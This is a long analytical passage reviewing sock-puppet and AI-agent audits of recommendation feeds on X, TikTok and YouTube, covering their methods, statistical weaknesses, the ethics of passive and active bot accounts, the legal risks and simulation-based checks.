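Across all accounts, the changes for left-leaning and high-reach posts are too small to distinguish from zero. Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but this was about 1.5 extra posts per hundred, while political posts gained more than five per hundred. The 80 percent figure for left-leaning personas can't be converted into a number of posts without that group's baseline.

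Morosini and colleagues note that right-leaning content gained about equally with both kinds of persona, which suggests that For You favours such content generally, whatever the user's politics. Ye and colleagues' balanced baseline would have hidden such a tilt. But the chronological feed already had more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although eight of the 14 personas were on the left. This imbalance could partly reflect the accounts the agents followed, which they chose from X's suggestions. The AI model that labelled the posts may also have recognised one side's content more readily.

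Another limitation is that the margins of error may be too narrow. The paper correctly calculates them by resampling personas, since all the accounts of one persona share a policy. But there are only eight personas on the left and six on the right, and resampling so few tends to understate the uncertainty. The sample also has no persona from Pew's "Stressed Sideliners", the politically disengaged group that makes up 15 percent of American adults.

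A robustness check in the appendix gives the best indication of what the agents' engagement changed. On each account's first day, when X had little data on it beyond its profile and follows, left-leaning content appeared 21.7 percent less often in For You than in Following. Over the first week, the gap was only 6.2 percent, and it stayed there afterwards. The amplification of polarising content fell from 48.4 to 32.8 percent. The amplification of right-leaning content fell from 29.8 to 24.2 percent, but that drop is well within the margin of error. The amplification of toxic and political content hardly changed.

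The paper interprets this as the recommender adjusting to each account. If so, engagement weakened the tilt in X's baseline recommendations, which fits the idea that a cold start caused part of the rightward skew in Ye and colleagues' neutral accounts. But much of the amplification appeared on the first day, so passive accounts with the same follows would probably have shown much of it. The audit also began on election day, so the news differed between early and later sessions, which complicates the comparison.

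Morosini and colleagues obtained an exemption from their ethics board and consulted a law clinic about scraping X. Their agents wrote nothing and had landscapes and similar images as profile pictures, but they posed as people and gave 14,095 likes. The team added delays between actions to imitate human browsing, routed connections through home internet addresses and automated the email checks that X uses to verify locked accounts. The drifters posted far more, but anyone who looked at one could see that it was a bot.

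### Age, location and gender

To test the profile signals, the team subtracted each content type's share of Following from its share of For You, and checked whether the difference changed with the stated age, the apparent location or the gender suggested by the name. Averaged over all personas, 2 of the 18 effects were significant at the 5 percent level, where about one would be expected by chance. An older stated age raised the difference for toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban state lowered it for polarising content by 1.6 points. Neither effect was significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender had no significant effect on any content type.

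When the same tests were run separately for each persona, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests for each of the six types of content also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to demographics, but in different directions for different users, so the effects cancel out in the average.

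This is possible, but the count of 26 is weaker evidence than it looks. The outcomes overlap, because one angry post about immigration can be political, right-leaning, toxic and polarising at once. Each persona's three comparisons also share one original group, so unusual feeds in that group can make several estimates significant together. Groups averaged about 15 accounts after the sign-up failures. The joint tests account for the shared group but not for the overlapping outcomes, and the paper calls this part exploratory.

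One persona provides a check because its original and alternative locations were both in California. The team set connections only by state, so X had practically no way to tell the two groups apart. Any "effect" of location for that persona therefore measures how far two identical groups differ by chance.

An account that states an age of 70 and behaves like a 25-year-old is useful for testing whether X discriminates by age, but even a firm result would be weak evidence of what 70-year-olds see.

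### Is an AI persona closer to a real user?

The AI agents opened the replies to 57.1 percent of the posts and liked 5.8 percent, but followed only 13 accounts after the initial selection. *Auditing the audits* bases its simulation on data from volunteers who recorded their own Twitter feeds. The data include 91,129 likes among 16.7 million posts shown, or about 0.55 percent. The agents liked posts roughly ten times as often as these volunteers, so a passive account, which likes nothing, is closer to the volunteers' like rate.

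The excess was partly deliberate. The prompt told the model to react to at least one post in five, so that X would have something to learn from. At 25 posts a day for 12 days, an account with the volunteers' habits would have liked one or two posts in total, which would have given X very little data, whereas the agents averaged 17. A realistic new account is therefore almost passive over two weeks. Established users have years of likes behind them, and neither audit had accounts like that.

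The prompt's rule could not work as written because the model judged each post separately, with no memory of its earlier choices. The agents reacted to a seventh post about the same speech as if it were the first, whereas a person might skip it. Each post also stayed on the screen while the model produced its answer, so even posts the agent ignored collected viewing time.

Unlike a passive account, an AI persona has preferences. Its likes depend on its politics, as real people's presumably do, but it is harder to establish whether politics influences them in the same way. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) examines whether AI agents reproduce the processes behind human engagement or only produce output that looks similar.

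*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated users against a field experiment with people on YouTube. In the experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news' share of what people watched by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the same change raised news' share of the agents' engagement by 1.33 or 1.11 points, depending on the dose. These similar results are encouraging but limited support for simulated users, because the total effects did not match and the two studies measured different behaviour on different platforms. Li and colleagues also dropped the 1,165 of 15,000 agents that never acted, even though passive accounts resemble those agents.

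The prompt can even affect whether a recommender appears to make a difference. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten posts at a time. Each agent took 16.9 actions per round when a recommender chose the posts and 15.6 with a chronological feed. The researchers considered this implausibly high and changed the prompt to encourage more realistic behaviour. With the strictest version, agents took about two actions per round, and the difference between the feeds narrowed or disappeared for the smaller of the two models. Newer models may well play a character better than GPT-4o or the small models in these simulations, but researchers will still have to decide how active the character should be.

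Morosini and colleagues reply that the model needs only to follow the same policy for all copies of a persona and be realistic enough to trigger personalisation, so it doesn't have to imitate people faithfully. They argue that any bias that adds the same amount to every group cancels out when they compare profiles. That is true, but a feedback loop can produce biases that differ between groups. For example, the model might open the replies under angry posts too often. If X shows slightly more of these posts to accounts with an older stated age, the model's extra engagement will enlarge the difference between age groups, and comparing profiles won't remove this effect. Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's behaviour may affect the level of amplification in their comparison between For You and Following.

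Both audits also show the extra variation that Duskin and colleagues avoided by keeping their accounts passive. The three drifters that started with The Washington Post followed identical rules but ended with 24, 73 and 150 followers. Morosini and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the model to always give its most likely answer, but their accounts still saw different posts and so developed different histories.

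Auditors can also give an AI model a smaller task that is easier to check. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a model only to judge whether a video matched an account's assigned topic and stance. A fixed rule then decided whether to watch, like and bookmark the video or skip it. On test videos that people had labelled, the model identified the stance correctly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the topic. There are no comparable labels for checking a model's guess about whether a 25-year-old in Tennessee would like a given post. Bots that replay a real user's recorded history don't need such guesses, but someone has to supply the history.

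Neither Chen and colleagues nor Morosini and colleagues ran passive copies of their accounts. On X, a fifth group for each persona would have had the same follows and an instruction to ignore every post. Comparing its For You feed with those of the active accounts would have shown how much of the amplification came from the agents' own clicks.

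## Whether passive accounts avoid spreading misleading content

Duskin and colleagues kept their accounts passive during the 2022 midterm election because, after several fraught American elections, they could not ethically justify the risk of "unintentionally amplifying, endorsing, or sharing misleading or ...". Any endorsement would indeed have been unintentional, since a script that likes posts can't tell which ones are false, and the team matched posts to its list of election rumours only after collecting them. To filter out rumours in time, the team would have had to recognise a new story about stolen ballots within hours. Such a filter could still have let through divisive posts that were true.

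The 2022 data give some idea of what active accounts would have endorsed. Across both feeds, 1,641 of the 90,544 posts linked to a site that often fails fact-checks. The table shows how many likes the accounts would have given these posts at three different rates, if they had spread their likes evenly across all posts.

| Share of posts liked | Likes in 24 days | Likes for posts with low-quality links |
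|---|---|---|
| 0.55%, the rate of volunteers who recorded their Twitter feeds | about 500 | 9 |
| 5.8%, the rate of Morosini and colleagues' AI agents | about 5,250 | 95 |
| 10% | about 9,050 | 164 |

Even accounts that liked posts as rarely as real people do would probably have endorsed a few unreliable sites. The table also leaves out rumours that came without a link.

Duskin and colleagues also defend passivity as normal behaviour, because the least active 75 percent of Twitter users posted a median of zero times a month. That figure covers original posts, retweets and replies, but not likes, so it supports using accounts that don't post but isn't evidence that such users don't click "like".

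### The actions that passive accounts avoid

A passive account never writes posts, so it adds no new material to the platform. It also never reposts, so it doesn't pass other people's posts on to its followers. The direct reach of a repost depends on how many followers the account has. By mid-November 2019, the random bots that started by following Breitbart News had 194 followers on average, any of whom might have seen what the bot reposted. A puppet with no followers would reach almost nobody by reposting, but the repost would still count as engagement with the original post.

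Even a hostile reply can help a post spread. Twitter trained its main ranking model continuously on users' interactions, so each reply gave the model another example of a post that people answer, and the 2023 code weighted expected replies far more heavily than expected likes. A bot that corrected every false claim could therefore help those claims spread. Until November 2024, replies could also earn the post's author money, because X counted some advertising views in the replies towards its payments, according to *X pay premium users engage with each other* (2024).

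Likes are the best-documented way for an account to affect what other people see. The system that Twitter described in 2023 found about 15 percent of the posts in home timelines by searching other users' engagements and follows. It found a larger share by comparing users' interests, partly through communities, and the more members of a community liked a post, the more strongly it associated the post with that community. A like from an account with no followers could therefore help a post reach strangers who resembled the account. For a puppet with a right-leaning follow network, those strangers would probably include the people most receptive to a right-leaning rumour.

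Passive accounts don't like posts, so they can't spread misleading content through likes. It is unclear how much spread this prevents, because Twitter's description of its algorithm gives no figure for how many more people see a post after one extra like. In X's current system, a transformer learns from all users' engagement, so a like can still affect other people's feeds, but outsiders would find the effect even harder to trace.

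### Follows and views

Passive accounts still follow people, and each follow raises the followed account's public follower count by one. Twitter's searches also used both follows and engagements, so an audit account's follows could influence what similar users saw. The company updated its communities every three weeks, so follows from September 2022 could have been included by election day.

A passive account's effect depends mainly on whom it follows. In the 2024 audit by Ye and colleagues, the right-leaning and balanced accounts together gave Donald Trump 60 new followers, a negligible number for a candidate with tens of millions. The accounts in the 2022 audit found people through retweets or Twitter's suggestions, which could include obscure users. For someone with 200 followers, one more is an increase of half a percent. Some of the people these accounts followed were also posting about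 election rumours, so the follows may have slightly helped to spread the material the team was trying not to promote. Following only large, established accounts reduces this risk but makes the follow network less realistic. Deleting the puppets at the end removes their follows but does not undo any influence those follows have already had on recommendations.

Passive accounts cannot avoid viewing posts. Under the rules in X's *About view counts*, any logged-in person who views a post adds to its view count, which everyone on X can see. This applies wherever the post appears, and repeated views by one person may count again. Twitter introduced these public counts in December 2022 (The Verge, *Twitter view count roll out personal info*, 2022), a few weeks after Duskin and colleagues finished collecting data. The accounts in the 2024 audit presumably did add to public counts, unless X recognised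 them as scripts and discarded their views.

A view by a script misleads nobody directly, because no person reads the post. It could still affect people if it adds to a view count that makes a claim look popular, or if the recommender learns from it. Learning from the view may lead the recommender to show the post less, though. A model that predicts likes has to learn from posts that people saw and did not like, so an account that never likes anything provides slight evidence against every post it loads.

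Views can also help people earn money from their posts. X began sharing revenue with creators in July 2023, so audits in 2022 could not contribute to these payments. To qualify when the programme began, creators needed at least 500 followers and 15 million impressions in three months (Peters, *X twitter ads revenue sharing program creators*), so an audit account's follows and views could in principle help someone qualify. From 8 November 2024, X calculated the payments from Premium subscribers' interactions. Ye and colleagues' accounts had no subscriptions and did not interact with posts, so they generated no earnings under that rule.

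X now pays for views themselves. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* counts unique views by Premium subscribers in the home timeline if at least half of the post is visible. Net Influencer's *X Details Eligibility Rules for New Original Content Rewards Program* adds that repeat views, promoted posts and fraudulent activity earn nothing, and that the older programme was due to make its last payments in mid-September 2026. A passive account with a Premium subscription can therefore earn money for people whose posts it views, including those who post falsehoods, unless X classes its views as fraudulent. Views from accounts without a subscription earn nothing, but X limits how much new accounts can load, and Ye and colleagues had to plan their data collection around that limit.

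Advertisers may also lose money. At the rate found in 2024, sock-puppet accounts that follow other users would load 70,000 to 80,000 promoted posts in every million posts. If X charged for these by the view, advertisers were paying for views by scripts.

### How much the remaining effects amount to

Twitter wrote in 2023 that it served more than 150 billion posts a day. At that rate, it would have served 3.6 trillion during the 24-day audit in 2022. The 90,544 posts that the audit accounts received would be about one in 40 million of these, and the 1,641 with low-quality links about one in 2.2 billion. The 2024 audit was much larger, but its 9.79 million posts over 49 days would still be only about one in 750,000, if daily volume was the same as in 2023.

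These fractions are too small for the accounts to have had a noticeable effect on the platform as a whole, but they are less informative about the effect on a single post. A post that appeared in both feeds of all 18 accounts during the same round of sessions in 2022 would have gained 36 views. That would be a large share only for a post with very few views, such as a hundred, and a post that obscure is unlikely to reach all 18 accounts.

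Large audits can also concentrate their views on a few authors. Someone who wrote 1% of the posts served in 2024 would have gained about 98,000 views in seven weeks. That would be a small gain for the politicians whom the recommender favours, since the congressional posts that Harwell and Merrill analysed for *The Washington Post* averaged about 72,000 views each. Neither audit team measured whether its accounts had changed what other people saw, but on these numbers any change from views alone must have been very small. The effect of follows is harder to judge, because they last for weeks and feed directly into recommendations.

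### Engaging a little

Some audits allow limited engagement. Morosini and colleagues let their AI agents like posts but not write or repost any. This kept the agents from adding new text to the platform, but they could still spread existing posts through likes, the channel that Twitter documented best. If the agents liked toxic posts as readily as other posts, between 550 and 760 of their 14,095 likes went to toxic posts. The number that went to false claims is unknown.

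To give the recommender a history without publicly endorsing anything, an auditor could click on posts or open the replies. Other users can't see these actions, but the platform can still learn from them. The auditor could also engage only with posts from a list that people have already checked, such as football results. This would show how a feed changes once an account becomes active, but not how it changes for accounts that engage with rumours.

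Some YouTube audits give artificial accounts selected watch histories and observe how the recommendations change. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) cites two. When the selected videos are misleading, the audit has to add views to them. An auditor can cap the number of added views, but a fixed cap of 50 would allow an increase of 0.05 percent for a video with 100,000 views and 50 percent for one with 100. It seems better to set the cap as a percentage of a video's existing views and to choose videos that are already popular. This limits the boost to any one video, though the total number of added views still grows with the number of accounts.

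### The question a passive audit cannot answer

A passive audit can show that right-leaning accounts encountered rumours more often in the algorithmic feed, as the 2022 audit did, but it cannot test whether liking one of those rumours would have brought more of them. This matters because the people who engage with false stories are presumably among those most likely to believe them. If engagement brings many more rumours, a passive audit will badly understate how many these people see. Duskin and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend studying such feedback loops in future work.

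By a rough estimate, a direct test would require hundreds or low thousands of likes, far fewer than the AI agents gave on X. Each right-leaning account loaded about 2,500 posts in the algorithmic feed, so it saw about 15 rumour posts if around 6 in 1,000 concerned a rumour. If ten of these accounts had liked every rumour post they saw while ten matching accounts stayed passive, the active group would have given about 150 likes, or 300 if liking had doubled the number of rumour posts shown. A reliable test might need several times as many accounts, because rumours come in bursts and one popular post can reach many accounts.

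Whether it is acceptable for audit accounts to like rumours depends partly on how much a like increases a post's reach. An auditor could measure this by liking a random half of a set of harmless new posts and comparing the two halves' view counts a day later. If the difference were too small to detect, the ethical objection to a few hundred likes would be much weaker, though some people would still object to endorsing a false claim about voting at all. Accounts could also mark rumours as "not interested" and see whether they disappear. This tests the feedback loop in the opposite direction, and if it affects other people's feeds, it should make the rumours appear less often. Auditors could also recruit volunteers who already engage with such posts, since recording their feeds adds no new endorsements.

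Passivity is well justified for a study of follow networks, because likes would have risked spreading misleading content without helping to answer the question. It is harder to justify as a rule for all election research. A team studying where engagement with rumours leads has a reason to accept a small, measured amount of it, and avoiding the question also has a downside if the recommender sends more rumours to people who click on them.

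### Deception and the law

A passive account is still fake, but it mainly deceives software, which Xiao and colleagues consider less troubling than deceiving people. They think deception in research can be justified if no less deceptive method would work, the study is valuable enough and bystanders face little or no harm. They contrast Bandy and Diakopoulos's eight puppets with a 2011 project whose 102 bots connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users, and write that projects like the latter should ideally go through ethics review and tell the users afterwards. Duskin and colleagues say automated accounts have the advantage of avoiding the privacy and ethical problems of research on human subjects. Websites' terms of service often forbid false accounts, and in 2016 Christian Sandvig, whose group named the sock-puppet audit, and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,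 the main American hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under that act. The judge left civil liability open and dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, but the Supreme Court narrowed the same act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Xiao and colleagues warn that fraud laws remain a risk, partly because courts can treat a company's confidential information as property. A platform can also sue for breach of contract, or restrict the accounts as Twitter did during the 2022 audit.

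## TikTok, where watching a video counts as engagement

TikTok automatically plays one full-screen video at a time until the user swipes to the next, and it records how long each one stays on. Any account that opens the For You feed therefore builds up a history of engagement, even if it never taps anything. On X, a passive account can follow fifty people and load its feed while giving the platform few signals of preference.

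### Why doing nothing still sends a signal

A TikTok account starts building an engagement history with its first video, whereas the accounts in the 2022 Twitter audit had almost none throughout. The auditor has to decide how long each video plays, and no choice is neutral. If the script plays each video for up to ten seconds, it finishes a ten-second clip but plays only a sixth of a one-minute clip, so the account may seem to prefer short videos. If it plays every video to the end, it spends six times as long on the one-minute clip. If it skips every video, the account behaves like a user who dislikes everything.

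*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much watching and skipping videos affect recommendations. One account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in For You, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Of the 200, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. In another test, several accounts started with the same history of watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the next recommendations for those that kept watching such videos, but 16 percent for those that skipped every video within two seconds. A script that skips quickly through the feed can therefore cut recommendations on the topic it was meant to study by about half.

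Following accounts also matters less on TikTok. Kaplan and colleagues contrast it with services where new users start by choosing friends or accounts to follow. TikTok advises users who want to shape their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

### A replication three years later

A follow-only account might still work on TikTok if follows had a strong effect. Boeker and Urman (2022) found that following a creator influenced the feed more than anything else they tested, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated that audit and parts of two others in January and February 2025, which took about nine person-months.

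They re-tested location, watch time, likes and follows in 17 scenarios. In each, two new accounts used TikTok's website at the same time, one as a control. The other usually differed in a single respect, such as connecting from Germany, playing videos with certain hashtags four times, or following 5 or 10 random creators per session. Each account was meant to go through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The team then compared the videos' hashtags and view counts.

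Location had a strong effect, but the old ranking of the other factors did not reproduce. Watching now seemed to have the most influence, then following other users, while likes mattered only if they matched a consistent set of interests. The earlier audits had found little benefit from watching more than 75 percent of a video, but Mosnar and colleagues found a much stronger effect when an account played it four times. The feeds of accounts that behaved identically were 10 percent similar on average, down from 35 percent in the 2022 audit.

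A check after the audit casts doubt on the new ranking. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people request the data a company holds about them, which the team did for its bots. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. The recommender may therefore not register the follows of an account that only follows others on the website.

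Follows may have seemed to affect recommendations less than watching only because TikTok never registered them. The 2022 audit also used the website, so a change in how the site handles follows could explain the new result without any change in the recommender. The exported data cannot show whether TikTok registered the follows, because it may leave out actions that the recommender uses. Accounts that liked videos on chosen topics saw fewer of these videos at first and many more later. If TikTok did not register those likes, something else caused the rise.

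The evidence that watching has the strongest effect is weak. Over a scenario, the watching accounts' feeds became only about 1 to 2 percent less similar to their controls' feeds, and most scenarios had a single pair of accounts. By a stricter measure, the similarity between control accounts with the same behaviour ranged from 2 to 28 percent. View counts were even evidence against the effect, because a feed's videos should become less popular as the feed becomes more personal. The videos shown to accounts that watched random videos for longer became only 2 percent less popular, compared with 38 percent for their controls.

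Problems with the older audits made them harder to reproduce. One team had published incomplete code, and another team's link was broken. In some of the original setups, bots watched videos matching their assigned interests for less time than other videos. TikTok had also changed. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the items in the feed, and the structure of the web pages changed several times during the replication. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the replication team gave up.

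Mosnar and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the content, because the earlier teams had not released the videos their bots saw. Mosnar and colleagues had also changed the hashtags, watch times and code, which could explain the different results too. When they repeated some scenarios within the same period, they reached the same conclusions, which suggests that such findings hold for weeks but not necessarily for years. They recommend continuous audits. Running the old and new procedures at the same time would also help, since any difference in results would have to come from the method.

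### Giving an account a party by watching

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave accounts a political leaning only by having them watch videos, without following or liking anything. The study ran from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each week, the team opened 21 new accounts on 21 phones and faked the phones' locations to make them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos, for one minute each, from eight channels aligned with one party. After a 24-hour pause, it opened the For You feed and watched ten videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, until the end of the week. Three neutral accounts each week, all with locations set to Georgia, skipped the first stage and watched only the For You feed.

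The team's write-up, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, describes the second stage as "passively scrolling". The accounts treated every recommendation alike, but their viewing still affected the feed. Political content jumped after the first stage and then declined, though it stayed above the level of the neutral accounts. Equal viewing times could cause such a decline, because every session adds evidence that the user has no special interest in politics. Committed partisans presumably watch political videos for longer, so their feeds may well stay more political than these.

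Of 567 runs, 323 were usable, and they produced 284,093 recommendations. The team had planned to drop runs with fewer than 500 videos but lowered the limit to 150. Three AI models labelled the transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations. Accounts seeded with Republican videos saw about 11.5 percent more content favouring their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos did. The Democratic-seeded accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content favouring the other side. These are presumably percentage points, because the shares of such content differ by a factor of two:

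| Content favouring the other side | Democratic-seeded accounts | Republican-seeded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos supporting the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Videos attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

Almost all of the gap comes from attacks on Democrats, but the label "anti-Democratic" covers both Republican attacks and complaints from people further left. A left-wing video condemning Joe Biden's foreign policy would count as favouring Republicans. Foreign policy was one of the topics on which Democratic-seeded accounts saw the most material from the "other side", so some of that material may have come from the left.

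The paper's definition of skew also seems to contain an error. Each account gets a score from −1, if all its partisan content favours Democrats, to 1, if it all favours Republicans. The paper defines skew as the Republican-seeded accounts' average minus the Democratic-seeded accounts' average. If TikTok treated both sides alike, with averages of 0.5 and −0.5, this would give a Republican skew of 1, whereas adding the averages would correctly give 0. The error is probably only in the wording, because the paper also reports that the skew stayed stable while the two groups moved apart, which fits the sum but not the difference.

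Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told PsyPost for *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that the For You page was a "uniquely clean setting". It is clean in that users can't choose the next video. But the videos used to give the accounts a political leaning differed in more than party. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. The team matched channels by followers and likes, but TikTok may still have responded to the difference between politicians and influencers, a limitation Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge.

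The neutral accounts differed from the partisan ones in both politics and viewing history, since they had none, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these differences. Accounts that had watched 400 gardening videos would have been a useful addition. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 accounts during the same election to compare different interests.

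Popularity does not seem to explain the skew. The team built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public figures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the observed skew was substantially larger than these models predicted. But TikTok does not publish how long people watch each video. If viewers watch attacks on Democrats for longer, a recommender that learns from watch time would promote those attacks even without any rule about politics. Ibrahim and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the cause is the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), used the word "bias" where the *Nature* version uses "skew". The team's 2023 audit of YouTube found a skew to the left, so its approach does not automatically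 find a skew towards Republicans.

The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. This agrees with the audit, but the survey covered a year that included Donald Trump's election victory and return to office, when pro-Trump videos would probably have increased under any algorithm.

After 11 November 2024, TikTok stepped up its bot detection and the audit had to stop. The original plan was to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration.

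### Reading the feed without playing it

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by collecting the recommendations without playing them. Yan and Wu did this in April 2025 for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), to check whether their accounts had acquired a political leaning. Their script requested recommendations from TikTok's servers through a logged-in account, read the identifiers of the first ten videos in the reply, and ended the session before any video could play. They made ten requests per account, but some failed, so each account yielded about 60 videos. The researchers then watched the videos in a separate browser. TikTok may still log these videos as served, but it has no watch times to learn from.

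In a pilot, passively watching a large random selection of partisan election videos did not give the accounts a clear political leaning. Yan and Wu therefore made the accounts search for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC and watch ten videos from each of five channels a day, for at least three days. Of the 20 accounts, 17 passed a check that required more than 35 percent political content and more videos from the intended side than from the other. Among those that passed, the left-leaning accounts received 45 percent left-leaning and 5 percent right-leaning videos, and the right-leaning accounts received 41 percent right-leaning and 6 percent left-leaning.

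Yan and Wu's failed pilot seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' *Nature* study, where watching alone was enough. Ibrahim and colleagues used the mobile app and concentrated on eight channels per account, whereas Yan and Wu trained their accounts through the website and sampled videos at random in their pilot. Mosnar and colleagues' data requests show that TikTok does record watching on the website, so repeatedly watching the same few channels may explain the different results, though neither team tested this.

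Yan and Wu's main question was whether TikTok arranges comments differently for people with different politics. The 17 accounts and five untrained ones opened the same 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. For each video, Yan and Wu ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their lists of comments differed and calculated

R = (r_between − r_within) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where r_between is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_within is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. R is near 0 if accounts from different groups differ no more than accounts from the same group. It is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group. This builds a measure of random variation into the comparison, which matters on a platform where identical accounts see such different things.

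The accounts saw almost the same top comments, but on some videos the order depended on the group. R for the order of comments was above 0.25 for more than a quarter of the videos. The differences were significant at the 1 percent level for 14 of the 65 videos, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. It is much less clear whether the order favoured an account's own side, because only five of these videos, all from C-SPAN's channel, had enough comments from both sides to examine. Right-leaning comments tended to appear higher for right-leaning accounts, but the pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent.

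Yan and Wu chose not to follow or like anything because this would have raised counts that real users see, and they expect their results to understate personalisation as a result. Excluding the three accounts that failed the check was reasonable for a study of comments, but it means the remaining 17 accounts can't be used to measure how readily TikTok assigns people a political leaning.

### Copying an account's history

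Two accounts trained the same way still end up with different histories, because TikTok shows them different videos. Kaplan and colleagues solved this by cloning accounts. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok's servers about what an account had watched and skipped. They rewrote the messages to look as if they came from a new account and resent them. The new account acquired the first account's history without playing any of the videos.

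To check the method, they made four clones of an account with an interest in cooking and fetched the next 200 recommendations for each of the five accounts, again without playing them. The clones received far more cooking videos than three accounts with no history, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the clones from the original or from each other. With 200 videos per account, moderate differences could go unnoticed. If 30 percent of the videos were about cooking, the 99 percent margin of error would be about 8 percentage points in either direction.

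Cloning makes it much easier to isolate the effect of an action, because the copies have the same past and differ only in what they do next, unlike the AI agents that Morosini and colleagues ran on X. Kaplan and colleagues could have some copies of one history skip all videos while others marked the unwanted topic as "Not Interested". Across 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten runs and by about the same amount in five.

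The result on "relapse" is harder to interpret. Some copies that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, and in 11 of 15 runs they then saw more of it than copies that kept skipping. When copies had been marking the topic "Not Interested" instead, the same happened in 5 of 15 runs. This shows that TikTok responds to renewed watching, but not that the old interest still affects its recommendations, since a new account that starts watching cooking videos also soon gets more of them. The study lacked the comparison needed to test this, in which a copy of the account that had skipped everything from the start watches the topic for the first time.

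Cloning could also help test whether paying attention to false stories brings more of them, a question the Twitter audits left open. One copy of an account could watch rumour videos to the end while another skipped them, and neither would have to like or share anything. The watching copy would still add views, and the replayed messages might too. An update to TikTok could also disable the method, because it relies on undocumented parts of the system and on security codes that the researchers had to reproduce. Such an audit would then be even harder to repeat than those that Mosnar and colleagues struggled with.

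### Which platforms suit a follow-only account

A follow-only account works best on platforms where followed accounts supply much of the feed and scrolling reveals little about the user. Of the platforms in these audits, X comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it has become less suitable as its recommender relies more on engagement history.

YouTube falls between X and TikTok. Ibrahim and colleagues point out in the earlier version of their paper that its users mostly choose the next video themselves, unless they use autoplay or Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. An account can therefore subscribe to channels and record the suggestions without playing anything. But hardly anyone subscribes to YouTube channels and never watches a video, so auditors can learn less about real users from such an account than from a silent account on X. In Shorts, as in other feeds where videos play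 by themselves, the auditor must choose how long to watch each video, just as on TikTok.

TikTok is poorly suited to passive sock-puppet audits because its feed depends mainly on what the user watches, and follows made through the website may not affect the feed at all. An audit of TikTok needs a stated rule for how long to watch each video, preferably applied in the mobile app. Where possible, it should collect recommendations without playing them.

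For other platforms, a small pilot can show whether the design is suitable. The auditor gives all accounts in one group the same follow list, gives all accounts in a second group an opposite list, and fetches the feeds without playing or opening anything. If feeds differ no more between the groups than within them, the follow network has no measurable effect on the feed. A data request can then show whether the platform recorded the follows.

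## Simulations that test what sock-puppet audits can show

A pilot can show whether a platform responds to follows, but not how much the results depend on other settings, such as how many accounts each puppet follows and how far it scrolls. Outsiders don't know how a live platform ranks posts, so they have nothing to check these settings against. In a simulation, researchers write the ranking rule themselves and can change one setting at a time. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti did this for a Twitter-like feed in *Auditing the audits*. A simpler model of a service like YouTube addresses the separate worry that accounts accepting every recommendation give a false picture of what people watch.

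### A simulated feed built from donated data

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti started with data from Horus, a browser add-on that recorded the Twitter feeds of 739 active volunteers between October 2022 and January 2024. The data included 16.7 million impressions, meaning posts displayed to a volunteer, and which of them the volunteer liked or retweeted. They used these data to train one model to predict likes and another to predict retweets. The most useful inputs included the post's age, the average length of its words, the overlap between the accounts that the user and the author followed, and the author's similarity to the people whose posts the user had last liked or retweeted.

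They then chose 6,363 real accounts at random from a database of French political Twitter and collected posts from the first half of March 2023 by 95,778 of the accounts that these users followed. The collection covered about two thirds of the accounts that the average user followed.

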